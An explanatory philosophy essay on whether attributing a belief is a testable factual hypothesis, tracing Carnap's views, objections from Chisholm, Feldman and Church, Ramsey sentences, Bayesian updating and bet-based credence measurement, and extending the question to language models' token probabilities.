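# Is attributing a belief a testable factual hypothesis? The argument, the objections and the case of AI systems

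## What does it mean to say that belief ascriptions are factual hypotheses?

A belief ascription is a statement that someone, or something, believes a proposition, such as "Ann believes it will rain", "the jury thinks he did it" or "the dog thinks the squirrel is up the tree". People use such statements to explain and predict what others do. In the 1950s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that an ascription is a factual hypothesis. On this view, it states a fact about the subject's mind, and evidence can count for or against it even though nobody else can observe the belief itself. Some critics reply that there is no such fact, and others that ascribing a belief doesn't state a fact at all. The dispute began with people but now extends to language models, the AI systems that produce text, because researchers routinely write that a model believes something or is confident of it.

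### Ann, the rain and the sentence about Ann

"Ann believes it will rain" involves three things that are easily confused. The belief is a state Ann is in. The proposition she believes is that it will rain, and her neighbour Bob can believe it too. The ascription is a sentence, which Bob can say about Ann while she is asleep.

When Bob says that Ann believes it will rain, his sentence is true if she has that belief, even if the belief turns out to be false because it doesn't rain. The philosopher Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, explains this by contrasting belief with negation. Anyone who knows whether a sentence is true also knows whether its negation is true, but not whether the sentence is true when "Quine believes that" is put in front of it. Surprisingly, Los Angeles is east of Reno, but nobody can work out from this whether the philosopher W. V. Quine believed it. A person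 can also believe one thing without believing something that follows from it. Stich remarks that mathematics would otherwise be much easier.

Replacing one name with another for the same person can make a true belief ascription false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses the standard example, in which Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, because she doesn't know they are the same person. So the truth of an ascription depends on how the subject takes the world to be, which facts about Superman's strength cannot settle.

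Evidence that it will rain is also different from evidence that Ann believes it will. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it bears on Ann's belief only if she has seen it or learned of the change in some other way. Her carrying an umbrella is evidence of what she believes, and it tells us about the weather only to the extent that she is a good forecaster.

### Belief and credence

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". A proposition, on the usual account, is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Different attitudes can be directed at the same proposition.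 If Pia hopes that it will rain, Ann believes that it will, and the day stays dry, Pia's hope is unsatisfied but Ann is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". In philosophy, the word does not imply doubt or religion, and a person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. A man can believe that plaid ties are hideous for weeks without thinking about ties. Most ascriptions concern standing beliefs like this one, which are awkward to check because they may have no visible effect at a given moment.

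People also believe things with more or less confidence. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard way to assign the number uses bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should be willing to pay up to $0.75 for a ticket that returns $1 if it is open and nothing otherwise, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. Goodman (2024) notes that some philosophers question whether the notion of credence is legitimate.

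A person can also have a high credence in something without believing it. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 in losing and yet, many people feel, not believe that the ticket will lose, since the draw is still open. The same person may simply believe that a child is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. "Ann believes it will rain" and "Ann's credence in rain is 0.8" are therefore different ascriptions, and evidence that supports one need not support the other to the same degree.

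### The thesis

The factual-hypothesis thesis combines three claims about a sentence such as "Ann believes it will rain":

1. The sentence is true or false.
2. What makes it true or false is a fact about Ann.
3. Observable evidence can raise or lower the probability of the sentence without ever entailing it.

A weak sense of "fact" is enough here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a very thin one, on which there are facts so long as the truth of a proposition depends on what the world is like. Even in this sense, the truth of Bob's sentence can't depend on his purposes or on how convenient it is to talk about Ann in this way. The relevant fact about Ann could be, for example, a representation stored in her brain, or a lasting tendency to draw certain conclusions and feel surprise at a clear sky.

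Carnap's *Testability and Meaning* (1936) calls every synthetic sentence a hypothesis, meaning every sentence whose truth depends on how the world is and not on the meanings of words alone, so calling a belief ascription a hypothesis need not imply that it is especially uncertain. His example was "There is a white sheet of paper on this table." To find out whether the thing is paper, one can look at it, touch it and, if doubt remains, run chemical tests. Each step checks a prediction that follows from the sentence, and because there is no end to such predictions, no finite series of checks can establish the sentence once and for all. Carnap concluded that nobody ever verifies a factual sentence in that sense. People confirm it by degrees, or disconfirm it by confirming its negation, and at some point they stop testing and accept it. Carnap thought that accepting a sentence always involves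 an element of decision, though in a case like the sheet of paper the observations leave almost no room for choice.

Confirmation, then, is support that falls short of proof. In the language of probability, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when

P(H | E) > P(H),

that is, when H is more probable given E than it was without E. This holds whenever E is more likely if H is true than if H is false (setting aside hypotheses that already have probability 0 or 1). Carnap himself was more cautious in 1936. He took it as widely agreed that confirmation comes in degrees, but doubted that anyone had yet shown how to express the degrees as numbers. A reader who shares the doubt can take the thesis in a weaker form, on which evidence makes an ascription better or worse supported and no figure need come out at the end.

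Carnap also distinguished confirmable sentences from testable ones. A sentence is confirmable if we know which observations would count for it, and testable if we also know how to bring such observations about. Some belief ascriptions are testable, such as one about Ann's view of the weather, which Bob can check by asking her. Others are only confirmable. If a diary turned up recording the private opinion of someone long dead, historians could recognize it as evidence, but they have no procedure for producing such a diary.

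Ann's belief differs from the sheet of paper in how an observer gets evidence about it. Evidence is direct when someone observes the thing the sentence is about, such as paper on a table in good light, and indirect when they observe something else and need further assumptions to connect the two. Bob's evidence about Ann's belief is always indirect. He sees her with an umbrella, but expecting rain would lead her to take one only if she also thought it would keep her dry and wanted to stay dry. In someone with different wants, the same belief leads to different behaviour, or to none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and is careful never to show it.

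Asking Ann what she believes does not remove the difficulty. According to a widely used principle, a person who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. This is plausible, but to infer Ann's belief from her "yes", Bob has to assume that she is not lying, that she has given the question some thought and that she understands it. Each of these assumptions is a further hypothesis about her mind. Ann may know her own belief in some more immediate way, but she can give Bob only a report. Other people are sometimes better placed than she is to recognise what she believes, particularly when the truth would embarrass her.

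Carnap's case for the thesis rests on this gap between belief and behaviour. According to Ambrus's *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei*, Carnap proposed in 1954 that belief is a theoretical construct, and added in 1955 that the meaning of "belief" cannot be explained in terms of stimuli and behaviour alone.

Philosophers have rejected the thesis in several ways. Some hold that an ascription only summarises what Ann does and would do, so there is nothing behind her behaviour for it to be evidence of. Others hold that incompatible accounts of her mind may fit everything about her equally well, in which case no fact decides between them. One could also deny that Bob is describing Ann at all, and say that he is using the sentence for something else, such as telling a useful story or vouching for her judgement.

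Eliminativism is compatible with the thesis that belief ascriptions are factual hypotheses. Eliminativists such as the philosopher Paul Churchland regard everyday talk of beliefs as part of a prescientific theory of the mind that neuroscience will overthrow. If they are right, nobody has ever believed anything and every belief ascription is false. These ascriptions would still be factual hypotheses, just as the chemists' claim that burning wood gives off phlogiston was a factual claim that evidence refuted. One can therefore accept that evidence bears on "Ann believes it will rain" and also think that the evidence will go against all statements of that kind.

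### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its output is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the process with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" A program picks one token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, perhaps "David". It adds this token to the question and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. The next token may be "Fincher". Longer answers are built the same way, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

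The drawing of tokens is called sampling, and it has settings that the user can change. The network first computes a raw score, x, for each token. The scores become probabilities through the formula

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T),

where p_k is the probability of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Suppose that there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 it has 0.88, and at 2 it has 0.62. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens from the lottery altogether. The same weights can thus give the same answer nearly every time or only somewhat more often than not, which matters to anyone who wants to infer a model's confidence from how often it repeats itself.

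Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on tasks with checkable results, until it responds like an assistant. This stage also affects how the model describes itself and how sure it sounds, so it may write "I'm not certain" more because of what the developers rewarded than because of anything we would call doubt.

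Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of sampled tokens, like any other output. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the reasoning can change the answer, and prompting a model to work step by step improves its results on arithmetic and logic problems. Reading the reasoning is much like listening to a person think aloud, and in both cases the words may not match the process that led to the answer.

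The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations differ with every text the model processes. Researchers with access to the network can record the activations and overwrite them to see how the output changes.

### The same question about a model

"The model believes that Fincher directed Fight Club" has the same parts as the sentence about Ann: a subject, a proposition, and a statement that somebody makes about the two. It is just as easy to confuse with similar claims. Suppose a model receives the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and gives the token "True" a probability of 0.75. This is the probability that the token comes next. It doesn't establish that the model has a credence of 0.75 in the proposition, because tokens are pieces of text and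 a credence concerns what a text expresses.

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers talk of a model's beliefs or confidence, they in general mean it literally, not as shorthand for something non-mental. Researchers back such statements with measurements, which suggests they think there is something to measure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four criteria for deciding when a model's internal state represents a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They therefore leave open a conclusion like the eliminativist's, that models have no credences and every statement attributing one to them is false.

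The evidence about a language model differs from what Bob has about Ann. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) imagined an investigator who wants to know what a robot means by a word, and who can either question the robot or calculate its answers from its blueprint and the laws of physics. A language model's developers have the equivalent of the blueprint, including every weight, and can calculate the model's next-token probabilities exactly. But they have no agreed rule for inferring what the model believes from those numbers.

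## Why did Carnap conclude that belief is a theoretical term?

Carnap began with nearly the opposite view. In a 1932 paper on psychology, he held that any sentence about a person's mind translates into a sentence about that person's body and responses to stimuli. "Mr A is excited" becomes a description of A's fast pulse and breathing, the violent movements that certain stimuli would set off, and the vehement, unhelpful answers A would give to questions. Ambrus writes the pattern as

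M if and only if (if S, then B),

where M is the psychological sentence, S describes a stimulus, and B describes a bodily state or a piece of behaviour. Carnap's examples at the time were feelings and sensations, but Ambrus thinks he would have treated beliefs in the same way. "Ann believes it will rain" would then translate into a collection of such pairs. If she sees a cloudy sky, she picks up an umbrella, and if someone asks her about the weather, she produces the sounds "It will rain."

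Carnap wanted the sentences of science to be checkable by more than one person. He thought that observing another person's experiences was logically impossible, and that even telepathy would not allow it. Nobody could therefore establish a law connecting experiences with behaviour, because that would require observing both. So a publicly checkable sentence about A's mind could only describe A's body. Carnap claimed that the same observations verify both "excited" and the long description of A's body, not that the two have the same meaning in the ordinary sense.

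He soon gave this up. By the mid-1930s he allowed that laws of nature might connect mental states with behaviour. In 1938 he wrote that an angry creature's movements are symptoms of its anger and not the anger itself, since the anger is sometimes present without them.

Carnap had also found a logical fault in definitions of this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* explains using the word "soluble". Suppose we define a thing as soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. A wooden block that never goes near water then counts as soluble, because there is no occasion on which it fails to dissolve. Likewise, if believing that it will rain is saying "yes" whenever anyone asks, then everybody whom nobody asks believes it. In 1936 Carnap turned to what he called reduction sentences, which put the test first:

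If someone asks Ann whether it will rain, then (she believes it will if and only if she says "yes").

This covers the occasions when someone asks and leaves the others undecided. Further sentences of the same form can cover more cases, but they need not give a complete definition in terms of what people can observe.

### The analysis of 1947

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Carnap noted that a true belief ascription can become false when we replace the sentence after "that" with a logically equivalent one. Two sentences are logically equivalent if the rules of the language alone show that they are true in exactly the same circumstances. According to Ambrus, Carnap illustrated this with propositions that Bertrand Russell had proved equivalent in *Principia Mathematica*. Someone who can't follow the proof may believe one and not the other.

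Carnap therefore needed a stricter relation between sentences, which he called intensional isomorphism. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they are logically equivalent as wholes and have the same number of parts, and each part of one is logically equivalent to the matching part of the other. "12 > 5" and "XII > V" are intensionally isomorphic. "12 > 5" and "3 × 4 > 5" are not, although they are logically equivalent, because the second has a multiplication where the first has a single numeral. This seems right for belief, since a child can believe that 12 is greater than 5 before learning to multiply. In *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, the logician Alonzo Church (1954) drew from this analysis the general criterion that two sentences express the same belief if and only if they are intensionally isomorphic.

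Carnap's analysis was that John believes that D if and only if there is a sentence, in some language John understands, such that

(a) the sentence is intensionally isomorphic to D, and

(b) John has a disposition to respond affirmatively to it as a sentence of that language.

Suppose D is "the earth is round" and John speaks only German. He doesn't tend to say "yes" to the English sentence, but he says "ja" to "Die Erde ist rund", which is enough for him to count as believing D. Condition (a) picks out which belief he has, and condition (b) lets other people find out whether he has it, because they can hear his answer.

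Feldman (1975), in *Non-propositional analyses of belief*, gives several cases in which a person's disposition to assent doesn't match what they believe. A chronic liar who believes that the earth is round denies it in every language he knows. A secret member of the Flat Earth Society, embarrassed by his opinion, agrees that it is round. One could defend Carnap by saying that the liar has a disposition to assent, but a stronger disposition to lie overrides it. This doesn't help with the flat-earther, who is disposed to assent but lacks the belief.

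Revising the analysis to ask what John would say if he were completely honest makes it circular, because an honest person is, roughly, one who affirms the sentences he believes to be true, and belief is what Carnap set out to analyse. The revision also doesn't cover every case, since an honest man who mishears the question can still give the wrong answer.

Feldman finds another difficulty in the words "as a sentence of that language". Suppose John is learning English, has mixed up "round" and "flat", and says "yes" to "The earth is round" because he thinks the earth is flat. If he is responding to an English sentence, the analysis wrongly implies that he believes the earth is round. If he is responding to a sentence of his own variant of English, there may be a separate language for every speaker at every time. We may also have to say what he believes the words mean in order to say which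 language he is responding in.

### Karl and the fox

In 1955 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised a related problem for a definition of meaning that Carnap had just published in "Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages". Carnap defined the intension of a predicate, for a given speaker, as the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the predicate to it. The definition matters for belief because the 1947 analysis depends on sentences having the same meaning. If behaviour were enough to define meaning, it might be enough to define belief too.

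In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm tests the definition on Karl, who speaks German. According to the definition, a thing should meet the condition for Karl's word "Hund" if and only if it is a dog. One day Karl sees a fox, takes it for a dog, and answers "yes" to the question "Hund?" The fox has now met the condition for Karl to be willing to apply the word, so the definition implies that "Hund", as Karl uses it, is true of this fox, even though Karl has made a mistake.

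Defining the word by what Karl does more often than not also gives the wrong result in some cases. If this is the only fox Karl has ever met, he has never applied "Fuchs" to a fox, so by the new definition his word "Fuchs" is not true of the animal in front of him. If he believes in unicorns and, the one time he thinks he sees one, is looking at a horse, then the horse meets the condition for his word "Einhorn".

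Chisholm thought the obvious solution was to define the intension as the condition that Karl must *believe* a thing meets before he will apply the word to it. This deals with the fox, since Karl believed it was a dog. But the definition of meaning now contains the word "believe", so defining belief in terms of meaning would be circular.

This argument against definitions is hard to answer, because Karl's "yes" depends both on what he means by "Hund" and on what he takes the animal to be. If "Hund" meant "dog or fox" to him, he could have said "yes" without making a mistake. But Karl's answer is still evidence about his belief, because someone who knows a little about his German can conclude from it that he probably thinks he is looking at a dog.

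### Belief as a theoretical construct

By the time Chisholm published his objection, Carnap had already stopped trying to define belief in terms of behaviour. He said so in "On Belief Sentences" (1954), a short reply to Church. Church had argued in 1950 that an analysis that mentions an English sentence doesn't state what John believes. If John stands in some relation to the English sentence "The earth is round", we can deduce that he believes the earth is round only by adding that this is what the sentence means in English. Church concluded that belief relates a person to a proposition, though he admitted that his objection would disappear if "English" were simply short for "the language with such and such rules of meaning". His objection concerns what a belief is directed at, so one can accept both it and what Carnap wrote about how we find out what people believe.

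Carnap's new proposal was to write "John believes that the earth is round" as

John has the relation B to "The earth is round" as a sentence of English.

The sentence does not imply that John knows English, or any language at all. It is equivalent to the same sentence with "Die Erde ist rund" and "German" substituted. Observations of John's behaviour can confirm it to some degree but don't entail it, which is why Carnap called B a theoretical construct. The liar and the flat-earther are no longer counterexamples, because what they say is only evidence of what they believe, and in their cases it is misleading. The drawback, as Feldman points out, is that "B" is not a word anyone already understands. Carnap was now claiming little more than that some relation between people, sentences and languages can be used to analyse belief sentences.

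According to Ambrus, Carnap wrote that he had already thought of belief this way in 1947 and had simplified his account. He also credited Herbert Feigl and Carl Hempel with making the view common among their fellow logical empiricists. A behaviourist can accept that some unknown inner state comes between a stimulus and a response. Carnap's construct goes further, because it is also connected to other inner states, such as Ann's wish to stay dry.

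In "On Some Concepts of Pragmatics" (1955), which appeared alongside Chisholm's note, Carnap conceded that the definition of "designates" should use "believes". Ambrus thinks that treating belief as a theoretical term answers Chisholm, since we can then mention Karl's other mental states when we work out what he believes. A definition can't be circular, but a theory can introduce several terms at once through the laws that connect them. In physics, for instance, force and mass appear in the same law.

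Chisholm could still claim to be partly right. He was defending a thesis he took from the philosopher Franz Brentano, that we cannot describe minds using only the kinds of sentences and terms we need for everything else. One could replace "he takes it to be a deer" with "his perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but Chisholm observed that only psychology would need such a term. Carnap's "belief" looks like a term of the same sort. Carnap could only hope that neuroscientists would one day derive the laws of psychology from those of physiology.

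### Jones and his neighbours

Historians of philosophy usually credit the idea that belief is a theoretical term to Wilfrid Sellars, who published *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* in 1956. Sellars imagined a community that can talk about public objects, behaviour and what people's words mean, but not about thoughts. When someone reasons aloud and then acts, the others can explain the action by what they heard. But people also act sensibly without speaking, and to explain this, a man named Jones proposes that inner episodes lie behind both speech and silent action. He calls these episodes thoughts and models them on speech, so they have meaning as sentences do, although nobody hears them.

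Jones first applies his theory to his neighbours, then teaches them to apply it to themselves. At first they have to infer their own thoughts from their behaviour. With practice they can say what they are thinking without consulting this evidence, and their reports usually agree with it.

This deals with an obvious worry about Carnap's view. Ann doesn't seem to infer her belief from watching herself pick up an umbrella, so it is odd to compare the belief to an electron. Sellars answers that people can learn to report directly something they first knew only through a theory. His model also helps explain how an inner state can have a content, which Carnap's bare relation B does not. But the thoughts Jones posits are episodes, so the story would have to be extended somewhat to cover standing beliefs.

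Feigl was already treating Sellars's question as settled in 1951. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had published a behaviour-based account of mental concepts in 1949, and Feigl remarked that Carnap and others had held a similar view twenty years earlier and had since abandoned it.

### How a theory gives "belief" a meaning

If we can't define "belief" in terms of behaviour, something else has to give the word its meaning. Carnap worked out his answer from 1956 onwards, mainly using examples from physics. He explained it in a 1959 lecture, which Psillos edited and introduced in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (2000). Carnap divided the vocabulary of a science into observational terms, such as "blue" and "warmer than", and theoretical terms, such as "electromagnetic field". Theoretical postulates connect the theoretical terms with one another. Correspondence postulates,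 or rules, connect some of them with observation. One such rule for "temperature" is to put a thermometer in a liquid and read off the number. This rule covers only some cases, because an ordinary thermometer works only over a limited range. Even together, the postulates give the term only a partial meaning. Carnap thought this was an advantage, because it leaves scientists free to add more postulates.

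Here is a very small theory of belief in the same form. For every person x:

1. If x is standing under dark clouds, x believes it will rain.
2. If x got wet yesterday, x wants to stay dry.
3. If x believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, x intends to take an umbrella.
4. If x intends to take an umbrella and has one within reach, x takes it.

It is too crude to be true, but it has the right parts. Number 3 is a theoretical postulate, and the others are correspondence rules. Nothing observable follows from "Ann believes it will rain" and the four postulates alone. If we add that she wants to stay dry and has an umbrella within reach, it follows that she takes it. In 1956 Carnap counted a theoretical sentence as empirically meaningful, roughly, if it contributes to a prediction in this way.

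The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1929 that one can remove a theory's theoretical terms without losing any of its observable consequences. Carnap arrived at the same idea independently in the 1950s, then found the passage in his own copy of Ramsey, which he had underlined and forgotten. The method is to replace each theoretical term with a variable and to put "there is" in front. For the theory above, the resulting Ramsey sentence is

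∃P ∃Q ∃R ∀x [(Cx → Px) ∧ (Wx → Qx) ∧ (Px ∧ Qx → Rx) ∧ (Rx ∧ Ux → Tx)],

where C is standing under dark clouds, W is having got wet yesterday, U is having an umbrella within reach, and T is taking it. In words, there are three conditions, P, Q and R, such that people under dark clouds have P, people who got wet yesterday have Q, people with both P and Q have R, and people who have R and an umbrella within reach take it. The words "believes", "wants" and "intends" have gone.

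Carnap used this to divide a theory into a factual part, which is the Ramsey sentence, and a part that only fixes meanings. The second part is a conditional stating that if there are conditions related in this way, then belief, desire and intention are such conditions. Carnap argued that the conditional has no factual content, because its own Ramsey sentence is a truth of logic.

### What is factual about a theoretical term?

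The factual part is surprisingly weak. In the example, let P be standing under dark clouds, let Q be having got wet yesterday, and let R be both. The Ramsey sentence is then true as long as everyone who is under dark clouds, got wet yesterday and has an umbrella within reach takes it, whether or not anyone has an inner state of any kind.

The weakness also affects statements about individuals. To turn "Ann believes it will rain" into a Ramsey sentence, we repeat the whole theory and add, inside the brackets, that Ann has P. Suppose the generalisation about umbrellas is true, Ann is not under dark clouds, and she stayed dry yesterday. We can let P be either standing under dark clouds or being Ann, in which case she has it. We can also let P be just standing under dark clouds, in which case she doesn't. So the Ramsey versions of "Ann believes it will rain" and "Ann doesn't believe it will rain"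 are both true, whereas a factual hypothesis and its denial should not both be true.

A richer theory would rule out many of these choices, since real beliefs have far more connections than the four postulates give them. Another remedy is to restrict what can count as P. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed Carnap's method in the 1960s and 1970s, required P to be an inner state with the right causes and effects. This excludes "standing under dark clouds or being Ann", which is not an inner state. Lewis also required that only one set of states fit the theory, and held that otherwise the mental terms refer to nothing. In his 1959 lecture, Carnap instead let a theoretical term stand for an arbitrarily chosen item among those that fit. He was content to leave the choice open because later research could narrow it.

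Feigl and Hempel were realists about theoretical terms, and Feigl held that theoretical entities exist in the same sense as observable ones. Carnap accepted neither realism nor its opposite. A theory that mentions electrons and its Ramsey sentence have the same observable consequences, so in his view no evidence could favour one over the other. Choosing between them is a practical choice of language, and it is more convenient to talk about electrons. Ambrus warns that Carnap's later papers on this subject discuss only physics, so we have to infer what he would have said about belief.

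If we apply the same view to belief, "Does Ann believe it will rain?" is an empirical question once we have adopted a language that contains the word "believe", and the answer depends on Ann, not on what is convenient for Bob. Whether beliefs really exist, apart from their role in the theory, is not an empirical question, and convenience is a good reason to adopt or drop the language. This is enough to make attributing a belief a factual hypothesis in the thin sense of "fact", provided the theory is rich enough to distinguish Ann's believing from her not believing. Those who want a stronger sense of "fact", as Feigl did, have to reject Carnap's assumption that two formulations with the same observable consequences cannot disagree about the facts.

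The two views differ less when the evidence includes the brain. Ambrus argues that Carnap could treat whether a belief always occurs with a certain brain state as an ordinary scientific question, and that he preferred to identify mental states with brain states where such correlations hold. Suppose neuroscientists found a brain state that occurs in people if and only if they expect rain, and that helps cause them to carry umbrellas and say "yes". Feigl could say that the scientists had discovered what the belief is. Carnap could accept all their results and add a new correspondence rule to the theory, but he would still regard identifying the belief with the brain state as partly a decision about how to use the word "belief".

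## How can evidence confirm or refute a belief that cannot be observed?

Bob can predict from "Ann believes it will rain" that she will take an umbrella only if he adds further claims, such as that she wants to stay dry. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. Some concern her other beliefs and her abilities, since she may wear a raincoat instead if she thinks her umbrella is broken, or she may forget the umbrella.

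Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. This interdependence, called the holism of belief and desire, makes the claim that an animal has a certain belief harder to test than the claim that something is paper.

### What a failed prediction refutes

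Suppose Bob predicts that Ann will take her umbrella, and she leaves without it. Let H be the hypothesis that she believes it will rain, and let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be his assumptions about her wishes, her other beliefs and her circumstances. His reasoning was

if H and A₁ and A₂ and A₃, then she takes the umbrella.

All that follows from the missing umbrella is that at least one of the four is false. Logic doesn't tell Bob which.

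The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. The particle theory of light, as physicists had developed it, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem concluded that this result refuted the assumptions behind the prediction as a group, and that a physicist could still have held that light consists of particles by changing another assumption. Belief ascriptions are therefore no harder to test in principle than hypotheses about light. They may be harder to test in practice, because people's desires vary so much that it is easy to invent one that protects a favoured account of what someone believes.

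Ann leaving her umbrella at home, for instance, has at least two possible explanations. She may believe it will stay dry and want to stay dry, or she may believe it will rain and want to get wet. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. But Bob can look for more evidence. Suppose he sees Ann take her washing off the line, still damp, before she goes out. If she expected a dry day, she would probably leave it there, and even if she likes walking in the rain, she has no particular reason to want wet sheets. This observation favours the explanation that she expects rain.

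### Updating on two observations

We can use probabilities to work out how much each observation should count. Bob starts out undecided about whether Ann expects rain, and 90% sure that she wants to stay dry. For simplicity, he ignores the possibility that she has no view about the weather, and he treats her belief and her desire as independent. These assumptions give the first column of numbers below.

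He then needs likelihoods, the probabilities of what he observes under each account. He gives Ann a 0.1 chance of leaving the umbrella behind if she expected rain and wanted to stay dry, since she is sometimes forgetful, and a 0.9 chance under the other three accounts. He gives her a 0.8 chance of taking in the washing if she expected rain and a 0.1 chance if she didn't. After each observation, he multiplies the probability of each account by the likelihood of that observation under it, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

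| Ann believes / Ann wants | At first | After the umbrella | After the washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain / to stay dry | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| rain / to get wet | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| no rain / to stay dry | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| no rain / to get wet | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Ann believes it will rain** | **0.50** | **0.17** | **0.62** |

Logic alone does not settle which assumption to blame for the missing umbrella, but Bob now has more reason to doubt that Ann expects rain than that she wants to stay dry. The probability that she expects rain falls from 0.50 to 0.17, while the probability that she wants to stay dry falls only from 0.90 to 0.83, because Bob had better reason to be sure of her wishes beforehand. If he had been undecided about her wishes too, the probability that she expects rain would have fallen only to 0.36. How strongly an observation counts against an ascription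 therefore depends on what the observer already knows about the person.

Evidence about Ann's desires can also change what Bob should think about her beliefs. Suppose she now crosses the road to avoid a lawn sprinkler, and the probability that she would do so is 0.9 if she wants to stay dry and 0.1 if she wants to get wet. Although the sprinkler has nothing to do with the weather, the probability that she expects rain drops from 0.62 to 0.49. This is because a desire to get wet would explain why she left the umbrella despite expecting rain, and that desire is now much less likely.

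### Measuring credence with bets

Bob's 0.62 is his own credence about what Ann believes. To measure her credence in rain, he could offer her bets, but the price she will pay for a ticket depends both on how likely she thinks rain is and on how much she cares about money. Frank Ramsey found a way to measure both in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* separates this problem of measurement from the problem of justifying claims about what rational people believe and desire. Readers of Ramsey have often confused the two problems.

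Ramsey assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by their credence that it will come about, added together. Say that Ann prefers dinner out to an evening at home, and does not care in itself how a certain coin lands. Bob offers her a choice between two bets. One gives her dinner out on heads and an evening at home on tails, and the other gives her the reverse. If c is her credence in heads, and d and h are the values she places on dinner and home, she will be indifferent between the bets only if

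cd + (1 − c)h = ch + (1 − c)d,

which simplifies to (2c − 1)(d − h) = 0. Since d and h differ, c must be 1/2. Bob has found one of Ann's credences without knowing how much she values anything.

He can now use the coin to measure her desires. He assigns dinner out a value of 1 and an evening at home a value of 0. If Ann is indifferent between a trip to the cinema and a coin toss between dinner and home, the cinema is worth 0.5. If she is indifferent between a concert and a coin toss between dinner and the cinema, the concert is worth 0.75.

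Finally, Bob offers her dinner out if it rains tomorrow and an evening at home if it doesn't. If she finds this exactly as good as the concert, her credence in rain is 0.75, provided that rain wouldn't make dinner out better or worse.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result in 1954. His theorem starts from a person's preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. The preferences must satisfy several axioms. The person must be able to rank all the acts, and if they prefer act f to g and g to k, they must prefer f to k. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states may affect the choice between them. The person's ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state in which those outcomes occur. Further axioms ensure, among other things, that the person can divide the states as finely as necessary.

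Given such preferences, Savage's theorem yields a credence p for every state and a number u, called a utility, for every outcome, such that the person always prefers the act f with the higher expected utility

Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s (with infinitely many states, an integral replaces it). Only one set of credences will do, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale.

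Ann's credences are inferred from her preferences between bets that offer the same prize. If she prefers a bet on rain to a bet on a coin landing heads, she must think rain more likely than heads. Ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. If she thinks these equally likely, and prefers a bet on rain to a bet on any 700 of them but a bet on 701 of them to a bet on rain, her credence in rain is between 700/1,024 and 701/1,024, or about 0.684.

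### Different credences, the same bets

This result is unique only if the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Let A be the proposition that Ann's employer will close this year. She would then be short of money, so suppose that a pound is worth twice as much to her if A is true. Her credence in A is 1/2. A bet that pays x pounds if A is true and y pounds if it is false is worth

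1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × y = x + y/2

to Ann. Her friend Pia has a credence of 2/3 in A and values a pound equally either way. The same bet is worth

2/3 × x + 1/3 × y = 2/3 (x + y/2)

to Pia. Pia's figure is always two-thirds of Ann's, so they rank all such bets in the same order. Either of them would just be willing to swap a ticket that pays £1 if the firm closes for 67p in cash. If Bob treats the value of money as constant, he will conclude that both have a credence of 2/3, and he will be wrong about Ann.

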